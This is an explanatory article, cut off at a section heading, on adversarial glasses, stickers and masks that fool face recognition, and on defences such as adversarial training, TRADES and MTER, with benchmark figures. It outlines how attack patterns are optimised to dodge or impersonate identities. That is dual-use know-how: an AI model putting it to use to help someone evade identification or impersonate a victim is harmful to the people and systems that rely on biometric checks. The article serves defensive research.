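# Defending Face Recognition Against Adversarial Glasses, Stickers and Masks

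## How does a face recognition system decide, and how can an accessory mislead it?

Face recognition automatically compares face images to identify a person or confirm their identity. Turk and Pentland first demonstrated it successfully in 1991, according to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images. People now use it to unlock phones and approve payments, border officers use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police use it to search for suspects. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, and someone who can work out how a network responds to an image can design a pattern that changes the outcome, while a human onlooker still sees the same face. An accessory attack puts this kind of pattern on something worn on the face, such as eyeglass frames, a sticker or a cloth mask.

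Defending against these attacks is difficult because ordinary people wear glasses and masks too. A system that rejected everyone with something on their face would stop the attacks but also turn away many legitimate users. How the system reaches its decision determines what a defence can usefully change.

### From photograph to decision

The system first detects the face in the camera image and aligns it, rotating and scaling the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. To show why alignment matters, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites FaceNet, an influential early model whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment.

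A neural network then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, the source of one of the most widely used recognition models, took a crop of 112 × 112 pixels and produced an embedding of 512 numbers. Training draws the embeddings of one person together and pushes those of different people apart. The system scales every embedding to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and compares two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

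similarity(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖)

Here f is the network and x₁ and x₂ are the two images. The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which is roughly the case for two unrelated faces. Deng and colleagues measured the angles on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of 13,233 photographs. With one ArcFace model, a photograph's embedding was on average 28° from the centre of that person's embeddings, and that centre was about 67° from the nearest other person's centre.

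The system decides that two embeddings show the same person if their similarity is above a set value, called the verification threshold. In *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculated the best threshold on LFW for each of 15 models. Converted from squared distances to cosine similarities, the thresholds are about 0.42 for FaceNet, 0.35 for SphereFace and 0.28 for ArcFace. A similarity of 0.30 would count as a match in ArcFace but not in the other two. Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that similarity scores are not probabilities and that no standard governs their scale.

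The system's owner sets the threshold. Raising it lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, but raises the false non-match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. The best algorithms can meet a much stricter limit on false matches. Grother and colleagues show that, at a false match rate of one in a million, one developer's false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023.

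An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a false match rate. ArcFace's strongest model scored 99.83% accuracy on LFW. On IJB-C, a harder collection of still photographs and video frames, the same model accepted 95.6% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

These error rates also exclude active attacks. NIST's required false match rate of one in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own unaltered face as someone else's. A system can meet that requirement and still accept an attacker wearing glasses designed to mislead it. NIST acknowledges in its guidelines that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks", which is one reason it allows biometrics only with a physical authenticator, something the user has.

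### One face, a gallery of faces, and faces never seen in training

Verification compares one face with one stored image, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Identification searches a gallery of stored faces for the person in the picture. In an example from Grother and colleagues, a search returns a ranked list of candidates, with Addis at 0.82, Bob at 0.44 and Christophe at 0.38. The system reports a match only if the score is above the threshold.

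The chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. With a false match rate of one in 10,000 and a gallery of 10,000 strangers, the chance of at least one false match in a single search is about 63%, if the comparisons are independent. Operators of large galleries therefore need much stricter thresholds than a phone does, but with a stricter threshold, a smaller drop in the similarity score is enough to avoid recognition.

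Face recognition systems also differ in whether they can recognize people who were not in the training data. Closed-set systems choose only among people seen in training. The network's last layer gives each of them a score, and the system picks the person with the highest. Open-set systems compare embeddings of people never seen in training. Their developers discard the last layer after training and keep the part that produces embeddings, so they can enroll a new customer from a photograph without retraining. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) describe the open-set case as harder and closer to practice. They also observe that open-set identification amounts to verifying the new face against every identity in the gallery.

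Closed-set systems are often easier to attack and defend in experiments, because they are ordinary image classifiers and researchers can borrow methods from image classification. Results on these systems may overstate how well a defence would work on an open-set system. In *FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, Tong, Chen and colleagues found open-set systems more vulnerable than closed-set ones under several types of attack.

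### What a worn pattern does to the score

Suppose a system has a similarity threshold of 0.35. Anna's face at the gate scores 0.62 against her stored photograph, so the system recognises her. When she puts on a pair of patterned frames, the score drops to 0.20 and the system no longer recognises her. Avoiding recognition as oneself in this way is called dodging. Ben, a stranger, scores 0.05 against Anna's photograph. With a different pattern on his face he scores 0.40, and the system accepts him as Anna. Being accepted as a chosen other person is called impersonation. The numbers are illustrative, but 0.35 is a realistic threshold, since Yang and colleagues' figures give that value for SphereFace.

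In angles, Anna moved from 52° to 78° away from her stored embedding, and Ben moved from 87° to 66°, with the threshold at about 70°. The two movements are similar in size, but Ben's is harder because he has to move towards one particular point in a space of hundreds of dimensions, whereas Anna can move in any direction that takes her away from her stored embedding. Yang and colleagues likewise describe impersonation as generally the harder goal.

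Adjusting the threshold does not protect against both impersonation and dodging. At 0.45, the system would reject Ben and still recognise Anna without her frames, but it would also reject more rightful users in bad light, and dodging would become easier. At 0.15, it would recognise Anna despite the frames, but many more strangers would pass for her. An operator who worries mainly about impersonation, such as a bank, can raise the threshold, while a watchlist operator can lower it.

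The attacker finds the pattern by optimisation, adjusting it step by step in whichever direction moves the similarity the desired way. Let x be the face image and δ a change to its pixels. Let M be a mask of the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel that the accessory covers and a 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is then

x + M·δ

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The mask confines the change to the worn object, and inside the object the change can be as large as the printer allows. Tong and colleagues state the attack on a closed-set system as a search for the δ that maximises the system's error on the true identity. Against an embedding model, the attacker instead minimises the similarity to their own stored image (dodging) or maximises the similarity to the victim's (impersonation).

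Much of the wider research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a network, studies a different constraint, under which the change may affect the whole image but must be small. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual limits. An L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any pixel, and an L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. A change limited in either way is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

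Faint noise and stickers change an image in very different ways. In a crop of 112 × 112 pixels, an attacker under an L-infinity cap of, say, 8 brightness levels out of 255 may alter all 12,544 pixels, but each so slightly that a viewer would probably notice nothing. The stickers that Tong and colleagues simulated on the cheeks and forehead cover about 20% of the image, or some 2,500 pixels. The attacker may repaint those completely but must leave the other 10,000 or so unchanged. There is no obvious reason why a defence built to withstand faint noise across the whole image would also withstand a conspicuous pattern covering part of it.

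The whole-face version is also hard to carry out in person, because nobody can wear faint noise that extends across skin, hair and background, and a camera would hardly record it. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 paper by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, introduced the eyeglass attack to address this difficulty. They reasoned that a person facing a camera controls only their own appearance, and that an attack resembling ordinary eyewear draws little attention and lets the wearer blame a failed match on chance. Three of the researchers wore printed, patterned frames, and all three evaded recognition in at least 80% of attempts. When impersonating a particular target, two succeeded about 88% of the time and the third only 16% of the time.

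Sharif and colleagues obtained those rates with full knowledge of the models, which were closed-set classifiers they had trained to distinguish ten people in one case and 143 in the other. The experiment showed that a printed pattern can still mislead a model after a camera captures it, but it is weaker evidence of how often one would defeat a modern open-set system. Later researchers put the patterns on hats, stickers, masks and bandages, and Wei and colleagues' survey also covers patterns projected onto the face.

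### What the attacker knows, and whether anyone wore the pattern

A white-box attacker knows the target model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the similarity. A transfer attacker lacks that access, so they build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Partial knowledge of the target can help. Tong and colleagues found that knowing its network architecture was significantly more useful to an attacker than knowing its training data.

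An outsider could also probe the target system repeatedly and learn from its responses, but a well-run deployment allows few attempts. If a system also checks for fakes, such as a photograph held up to the camera, NIST allows at most ten consecutive failed attempts before it requires a delay ahead of each further try, and at most 100 before the system must switch off biometric authentication. The limits for systems without such checks are stricter.

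The adaptive attack matters most for judging defences. An adaptive attacker designs the pattern with knowledge of both the defence and the recognition model. Suppose a defender places a detector in front of the matcher. A white-box attacker who optimises against the matcher alone may produce a pattern that the detector catches every time, which makes the defence look excellent. An adaptive attacker looks for a pattern that misleads the matcher and also passes the detector. Authors define "white-box" differently. Kilany and Mahfouz include knowledge of the defence, but in many experiments labelled "white-box" the attacker has access only to the recognition model.

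Most tests of defences also use digital simulations instead of real glasses. In these tests, a "physically realisable attack" is a pattern that could be printed and worn, but that the experimenter pastes into the image file using the masked formula above. Tong and colleagues defend this practice because it is much faster than printing and photographing, and because a simulated attacker faces fewer constraints than a real one, so real-world robustness should be at least as high as robustness in simulation.

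The argument is reasonable because a real pattern loses some of its effect to the printer's limited colours, shadows, turns of the head, and the camera's noise and compression. Wei and colleagues report that patterns designed without accounting for the camera's processing lose much of their effect. But the bound holds only for the kinds of object the experimenter simulated, and only if the simulated attack was strong. Tests with flat stickers in an image file are therefore weak evidence about a textured 3D mask.

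*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides tests with printed and worn objects into two levels. In the laboratory, researchers photograph a wearer under controlled light and feed the picture to a model or a commercial service. In the field, the wearer tries to unlock a real phone or use a real payment app. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), recent physical attacks are more robust and transfer better between models, but they often need fabrication, special equipment or a pattern optimised for one particular person.

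### How researchers score a defence

Clean accuracy is recognition accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. A defence that lowers it makes recognition less reliable for all users, even if no attacker ever appears. Robust accuracy is recognition accuracy on images altered by a particular attack at a particular strength, and the figure means little unless both are stated. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal.

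Robust accuracy and attack success rate sometimes add up to 100%, depending on how the success rate is calculated. Suppose a model identifies 95 of 100 people correctly, but only 57 of those 95 once they put on patterned glasses. Robust accuracy is 57%. Yang and colleagues count every wrong decision after the attack, which gives a dodging success rate of 43%. A tester who counts only the 95 people the model recognised without the glasses would report 38 out of 95, or 40%.

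The gap is wider for impersonation. An attacker who fails to pass for the chosen victim may still prevent the system from recognising him, so robust accuracy can be poor even when the impersonation rate is low. Success also depends on the threshold. Ben's pattern, at 0.40, succeeds at a threshold of 0.35 but fails at 0.45.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene at several points. During training, they can use adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels, to try to make the embedding change less when a pattern appears. They can also add a check that rejects suspicious images before matching. Many systems already test whether a live person is present, but that test alone may not stop someone in patterned glasses, because they are a live person showing a real face.

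The defender can also find the region of the image that carries the pattern and cover or redraw it before the network computes an embedding. Where measured robustness is not enough, a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can establish that no attack within a stated limit changes a given decision. The system can also take additional pictures from a second angle, at a later moment or in infrared, so that the same pair of glasses has to work in every view.

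## What does adversarial training do to a face embedding model?

Ordinary training uses only unaltered photographs, so a tiny change chosen by an attacker can move an embedding a long way. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network as it learns and adjusts it so that it still matches the attacked faces to the right people. The finished model is no larger or slower than one trained the ordinary way, because all the extra work happens during training.

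### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Yang and colleagues write the objective for face recognition as two nested problems:

min over ω, W of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ηᵢ in S of L( f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W )

Here f is the network that computes embeddings, and ω is its parameters. The photograph xᵢ shows the person yᵢ, and ηᵢ is the attacker's change to it. W is the weight matrix of a classifier that developers use only during training, with one column for each person in the training set. The loss L measures that classifier's error. S is the set of changes that alter no pixel by more than ε, a limit called an L-infinity cap. This cap excludes patterned glasses, which can change the pixels they cover by any amount, and models trained under it resist such glasses poorly.

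The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change to each photograph. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low anyway. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within the cap.
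2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any pixel that has gone beyond the cap back to the limit. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image, with the person's correct identity as the label.

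In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

η ← Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y, W)) )

where Π is the projection onto S. Yang and colleagues used a cap of 8 brightness levels out of 255, steps of one level and nine steps. A pixel that starts at 120 and moves upwards every time reaches 128 after eight steps, and the projection cancels the ninth. Each batch needs nine passes through the network to build the attack and one more to learn from it, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

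The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full size ε. Training on FGSM images alone can make a network seem safer than it is. In *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, Zhong and Deng (2019) trained a network this way to read handwritten digits. It identified 99.6% of digits correctly on clean images and 99.9% under the single-step attack, but only 3.1% under an attack that took many small steps. It had apparently learned to recognise traces of the single-step attack. Even training on many-step attacks covers only those that PGD found. It doesn't prove that the network will resist the attacks PGD missed, so the network's robustness still has to be measured.

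### Which loss should the training attack increase?

The objective above comes from image classification, where the model produces the same kind of output in training and deployment. The real attacker of an open-set system wants to change the distance between two embeddings, which is computed without W. A developer therefore has to choose whether the simulated attacker should increase the classifier's loss or change the feature distance directly.

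Attacking the classifier is simpler. Each column of W acts as a centre for one training identity, so an attack increases the loss by pushing a face away from its own centre or towards someone else's. This resembles dodging and impersonation among the people in the training set. Yang and colleagues built all their adversarially trained models this way, then tested them with attacks on feature distance. Zhong and Deng doubt that the approach suits open-set recognition, where there can be millions of training identities.

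To attack feature distance, the developer needs at least two photographs. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) sets out the min-max problem for the triplet loss, which compares an anchor photograph x with another of the same person, x⁺, and one of a different person, x⁻:

L = ‖F(x) − F(x⁺)‖ + max(0, m − ‖F(x) − F(x⁻)‖)

The first term pulls the two photographs of one person together, and the second pushes the stranger at least a distance m away. This loss depends on three images, while a classifier's depends on one, and the paper's general formulation lets the attacker alter all three. Most face recognition systems face a weaker attack, since an attacker at a gate controls their own appearance but not the stored photograph. The paper also points out a difficulty that classifiers do not have, which is that the nearest thing to a correct answer in an embedding model is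 the centre of a person's embeddings, and this centre keeps moving until training ends.

Both choices leave open whether robustness learned on some people protects others. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, found that defences trained on known classes of objects generalised poorly to unseen classes. But their networks had to flag unfamiliar kinds of object, which is a different task from comparing two embeddings. Results on faces are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues measured large gains on test photographs of people who were mostly not in the training data, as did Zhong and Deng.

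### How margin losses enter

Most modern face models learn with a margin loss, which makes the training task harder than simply picking the right person. ArcFace adds a fixed angle m to the angle between a face and its own centre before it calculates the loss:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_k) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle to the correct centre, the θ_k are the angles to the other centres, and s is a scaling constant. CosFace subtracts m from the cosine, giving cos θ_y − m, and SphereFace multiplies the angle by m, giving cos(m·θ_y). To train ArcFace on adversarial images, a developer replaces only L in the min-max objective with the ArcFace loss.

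Zhong and Deng used s = 64 and, for two of their three training sets, a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Suppose an attack has moved a face to 40° from its own centre, while the nearest other centre is 67° away. A plain classifier would still identify the person correctly, with cosines of 0.77 and 0.39. ArcFace adds the margin to the 40°, making it 69° and lowering the first cosine to 0.36, so the loss is calculated as if the face were closer to the wrong person. The network therefore has to move attacked faces well inside their own region, and it may not be able to do that without making different people harder to tell apart.

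Adversarial training had mixed results on face models, as the figures below show, although evidence from object recognition had suggested it would work well. Face models already scale every embedding to the same length, and *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* reports that the same kind of scaling improves robustness in object recognition when combined with PGD training.

### How TRADES differs

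In the PGD objective above, the network learns only from attacked images. TRADES, a 2019 method for image classifiers, separates accuracy from stability:

min over the parameters of [ L(clean image, correct label) + β · max over η in S of D(output on the clean image, output on the attacked image) ]

D measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary photographs. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, even if the original answer was wrong, and the attack searches for the image that changes the output most. The developer chooses β, and a larger value makes the output more stable under attack but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

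### What RobFR measured

Yang and colleagues first released RobFR in 2020, as *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, and later added defences to it. The benchmark covers 15 ordinary models, nine defended ones and two commercial services. Four of the ordinary models were public releases, and Yang and colleagues trained the other 11 on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs. Six of those 11 use different network architectures with the same plain softmax loss, and five use different losses on one architecture, IResNet50. The team tested dodging on pairs of photographs of the same person and impersonation on pairs of different people.

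Their main measure is the minimum perturbation, the smallest cap at which the attack succeeds on a given pair. They reported the median over all pairs, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary attack strength. They used FGSM, two iterative attacks and a slower method by Carlini and Wagner (C&W) that searches directly for the smallest sufficient change. One of the iterative attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM), is PGD without the random start.

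The ordinary models were all fragile. Under BIM with an L-infinity cap, the median dodging attack needed a change of only 1.06 to 1.78 brightness levels out of 255, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the loss, and that larger networks resist better than light ones designed for phones. Their figures support ranking architecture above loss, but only by a modest margin. The dodging figure ranged from 1.17 to 1.66 across architectures trained with softmax, and from 1.41 to 1.78 across losses on IResNet50. ArcFace and CosFace, the most accurate losses, did not consistently improve robustness, and on IResNet50 plain softmax resisted impersonation better than either.

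Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging for 14 of the 15 models (all except FaceNet), even though impersonation is generally harder. The thresholds probably explain this. The best LFW threshold for the IResNet50 ArcFace model, which Yang and colleagues call ArcFace-IR, corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.28. Photographs of two strangers start with a similarity near 0, so impersonation has to raise it only a little. Two photographs of one person usually start far above the threshold, so dodging has to lower the similarity by more.

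When Yang and colleagues built an attack on one model and tried it on another, impersonation was harder than dodging. Attacks transferred best between models with similar architectures or similar losses, and lightweight networks were easy to attack. The strongest transfer attack hid four small squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks at each step, so that the pattern could not depend on the few regions one model relied on most. In tests that are now several years old, images built this way against four public models fooled Microsoft's service in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service resisted better, but Yang and colleagues did not consider it reliable enough for security-critical use.

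Yang and colleagues repeated the LFW tests on three other datasets and reached similar conclusions about the same models. They used single frames from the video clips in YouTube Faces, along with CFP-FP, which pairs frontal photographs with profiles, and MegaFace.

Three of the nine defended models are ordinary models with a filter applied to the input image: JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of brightness levels, or random resizing and padding. The other six were trained adversarially. The table compares them with the undefended ArcFace-IR. The more robust a model is, the larger the perturbation needed to fool it.

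| Model | LFW accuracy | Errors in 6,000 pairs | L-infinity BIM, dodging | L-infinity BIM, impersonation | L2 C&W, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-IR, undefended | 99.7% | 18 | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 24 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 24 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 36 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 522 | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
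| TRADES | 91.0% | 540 | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
| SphereFace, PGD-trained | 88.9% | 666 | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 |
| AM-softmax, PGD-trained | 85.0% | 900 | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 |
| CosFace, PGD-trained | 86.2% | 828 | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 |
| ArcFace, PGD-trained | 87.7% | 738 | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |

PGD training raised the median perturbation needed for dodging from 1.72 levels to 10.34, a factor of six. At 8 levels, the largest change used in training, the attack failed on more than half of the pairs. Some of the robustness carried over to L2 attacks, which the models had not been trained on, but under C&W the gain was only a factor of about two and a half. TRADES did slightly better than PGD training on most measures, at nearly the same accuracy.

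JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels seem to help moderately against BIM but not against C&W, where models with these defenses perform within the range of undefended models. Random resizing and padding did better, but the results may overstate its effectiveness, because an attacker who knows about the random resizing can average over many resizings while building the pattern.

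The margin losses did not produce better defended models overall. Compared with plain PGD training, all four reduced clean accuracy further and made models slightly less robust to dodging. Three of them made models more resistant to impersonation, by up to a quarter with SphereFace.

### Eighteen errors against 522

Accuracy on LFW falls from 99.7% for the undefended ArcFace-IR to 91.3% for the PGD-trained model, which means 29 times as many mistakes. LFW's standard test has 6,000 pairs of photos, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. The undefended model gets 18 pairs wrong, and the PGD-trained model gets 522 wrong.

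If those errors divide evenly between the two halves, the PGD-trained model accepts about 261 of 3,000 pairs of different people, or nearly 9%. To approach NIST's limit of one in 10,000, an operator would have to raise the threshold and reject many more legitimate users. LFW is also an easy test by current standards, and Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each model on the test set.

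The comparison cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training because the two models also differ in training data and loss. Yang and colleagues trained ArcFace-IR on MS-Celeb-1M but used CASIA-WebFace for adversarial training. According to Zhong and Deng, CASIA-WebFace contains 0.49 million images of 10,575 people, while a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M has 3.8 million images of 85,164 people. Yang and colleagues also trained the plain PGD model with a different loss from ArcFace-IR, and they do not list its backbone, the underlying network architecture.

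RobFR's adversarially trained ArcFace model is a closer match to ArcFace-IR. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) lists its backbone as IResNet50 and its training set as CASIA-WebFace, so it has the same backbone and loss as ArcFace-IR and differs only in the training data and the adversarial training. The model's accuracy is even lower, at 87.7%, or 738 errors.

The smaller training set accounts for little of this. Zhong and Deng trained an undefended ArcFace model with a similar 50-layer network on CASIA-WebFace, and it made 30 errors on LFW (99.5% accuracy). Changing the data therefore adds perhaps a dozen errors, and the remaining 700 or so come from adversarial training as Yang and colleagues did it.

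### A penalty on the embedding itself

Zhong and Deng's method, margin-based triplet embedding regularisation (MTER), reduced accuracy much less. It starts from a model that already recognises faces well, keeps the normal ArcFace loss on clean photographs and adds a penalty for embeddings that an attacker can move too easily.

In each round, half of the training identities serve as sources and the other half as targets. The method takes a source photograph x_s and a target photograph x_t of someone else, and looks for a small change Δ that brings the two embeddings together:

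Δ = the change that minimises ‖E(x_s + Δ) − E(x_t)‖², with no pixel changing by ε or more

E is the embedding, scaled to length 1. This is an impersonation attack on feature distance, and the classifier has no part in it. The penalty, averaged over all pairs in the batch, is then

R = max( 0, m + ‖E(x_s + Δ) − E(x_s)‖² − ‖E(x_s + Δ) − E(x_t)‖² )

The penalty falls to zero only when the attacked face is closer to its own original than to the target by at least the margin m. Suppose m is 0.2 and the attack leaves the face at a squared distance of 0.9 from its original and 0.6 from the target. The penalty is then 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5, and training pushes the embedding back toward the original. Once the squared distances are 0.3 and 1.5, the sum is negative and the penalty is zero. Zhong and Deng chose margins from 0.2 to 1.4, depending on the training set, and found that fine-tuning usually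 converged within three passes through the data.

Zhong and Deng tested MTER by trying to get each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW matched to each of five chosen people. An attempt counted as a hit if it passed a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000. They compared MTER with the undefended model and with simpler adversarial fine-tuning, which added attacked images to the training without the triplet penalty. The table gives hit rates for the iterative attack, so lower is better.

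| Training set | Method | Hit rate, 5 levels | Hit rate, 10 levels | LFW accuracy | YouTube Faces accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Undefended | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Adversarial fine-tuning | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace | MTER | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2 | Undefended | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Adversarial fine-tuning | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
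| VGGFace2 | MTER | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | Undefended | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | Adversarial fine-tuning | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | MTER | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% | 96.9% |

Almost any attacker could pass as almost any target against the undefended models. MTER cut the hit rate at 5 levels to between 3.5% and 7.9%, and LFW accuracy barely changed. The drop in accuracy is easier to see on YouTube Faces, where the CASIA-WebFace model fell from 95.6% to 94.8%, which means about 260 errors in 5,000 comparisons instead of 220.

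The protection was much weaker at 10 levels, especially for the model trained on the most identities. Zhong and Deng recommend fine-tuning such a model on a dataset with fewer people and more photographs of each. When they fine-tuned the MS-Celeb-1M model on VGGFace2, the hit rate at 10 levels fell from 61.4% to 19.5%, and LFW accuracy was 99.5%.

### Why the two studies disagree about the cost

The triplet penalty cannot be the main reason for the small loss of accuracy, because the loss was nearly as small with the simpler adversarial fine-tuning, which lowered LFW accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Both of Zhong and Deng's methods start from a trained model and continue to learn from clean photographs, whereas RobFR's objective trains the network only on attacked images. These two differences are a plausible explanation, though neither study tested it by changing only them.

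Details of the training recipe may also explain some of the difference. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that adversarially trained models can be sensitive to settings that earlier work usually neglected, and that poor settings can make a method look worse than it is. Its experiments used small images of objects. If the same holds for faces, a better-tuned recipe than the one behind RobFR's 91.3% might lose less.

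The tests also differed in difficulty. Zhong and Deng tested only impersonation, the goal of the attack they used in training, and they tested with the same kind of attack. By their formula, it took about six steps at 5 levels and 12 at 10 levels. Yang and colleagues tested both impersonation and dodging, using 20 steps for their iterative attacks and 100 for C&W. A model can keep its clean accuracy because it has not become very robust, and a short attack may fail to reveal this.

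A later retest, *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), suggests that this happened to some extent. It compares several defences on LFW by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On clean photographs, MTER had an equal error rate of 2.62%, against 0.44% for an undefended ArcFace model. That is about 157 errors in 6,000 pairs instead of 26, a larger loss of accuracy than Zhong and Deng found but far smaller than RobFR's. Under white-box PGD, the rate rose to 61.06% with MTER and 99.71% without any defence, both worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

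The retest has its own weaknesses. It supports a rival defence, relies on Zhong and Deng's released implementation, and does not use the same training data for every method. It still weakens the case that MTER makes a model robust with almost no downside. Another design, combining adversarial training with layers that filter noise inside the network, did better in the same comparison, with an equal error rate of 0.93% on clean photographs and 31.29% under PGD.

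### Where accuracy and robustness stand now

Recent work has not settled how much clean accuracy adversarial training sacrifices. In their survey, Kilany and Mahfouz still describe PGD training of ArcFace and CosFace models as trading clean accuracy for robustness. No newer benchmark appears to have repeated RobFR's comparison with the same data, backbone and loss for the adversarially and normally trained models. Fine-tuning still seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) included two-step PGD attacks of up to 24 levels in their training and kept clean accuracy on LFW at 99.5%, but they tested only 216 pairs, so that figure means a single error.

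Published losses in LFW accuracy range from nothing measurable to almost 15 percentage points, and the methods that lose the least were either tested against weaker attacks or did badly against stronger ones. LFW is also too easy to separate the best models, because a handful of errors decides their ranking. A more informative test would fix the false match rate at one in 10,000, run multi-step impersonation and evasion attacks on each model, and count how many rightful users the model rejects, a number that none of these studies reports.

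## Can a model be trained to withstand adversarial glasses and stickers?

Yang and colleagues, like Zhong and Deng, trained their face models against faint changes spread over the whole image, which nobody could wear. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that this kind of training did very little to protect a model against patterned glasses. They then trained models against an attack that repaints a rectangle somewhere in the image, a method they called defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). Models trained this way resisted simulated glasses far better, although the system they tested only had to tell ten people apart.

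### Two standard defences against eyeglass frames

Wu and colleagues started from VGGFace, a 39-layer network for recognising 2,622 celebrities, and adapted it to recognise ten people. The adapted model correctly identified 465 of 470 test photographs (98.94%). They then digitally added eyeglass frames to the photographs, like the ones Sharif and colleagues used. The frames cover 6.5% of a 224 × 224-pixel image.

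The attack is white-box dodging, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong name. Undefended models have almost no resistance to it. In Sharif and colleagues' digital version, which allowed up to 300 adjustments, the simulated attackers avoided recognition in every attempt on all three models.

Wu and colleagues tried adversarial training with PGD and randomised smoothing, two defences developed against norm-bounded perturbations. Their released adversarially trained models include one trained on perturbations capped at 8 brightness levels out of 255, and another with the same cap and a curriculum that starts with weak attacks and moves on to stronger ones. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Researchers value smoothing mainly because it allows proofs of robustness, but the relevant measure here was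 how often its answer was right.

On 470 photographs, accuracy under strong attack stayed below 40% with adversarial training and below 20% with smoothing. Random guessing among ten people would score about 10%. Both defences also did poorly against stickers on stop signs, so the weakness is not limited to faces.

### Why resistance to faint noise did not help

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the attacks used in training and those used against the model in practice. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the pattern changes every colour value inside the frames by 100 levels, more than 12 times the training cap of 8. With three colour values per pixel, that change has a Euclidean length of about 9,900 levels. Changing every pixel in the image by 8 levels gives a length of only about 3,100. By either measure, the change to the frames is far larger than any used in training.

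The defender needs a limit that allows very large changes, but only in part of the image. Raising the cap until it includes the frames would not work, because with a cap of 128 levels an attacker could turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, and no network could then tell two people apart.

Smoothing probably fails for a related reason. Each copy of the image gets different random noise, but the frames stay in the same place in all of them, so their pattern influences every vote. Heavy noise may also hide details elsewhere in the face that could have outweighed the frames.

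Wu and colleagues report in their appendix that the same models did resist norm-bounded attacks. This suggests that the training worked, but against a different threat from glasses and stickers.

### The rectangular occlusion attack

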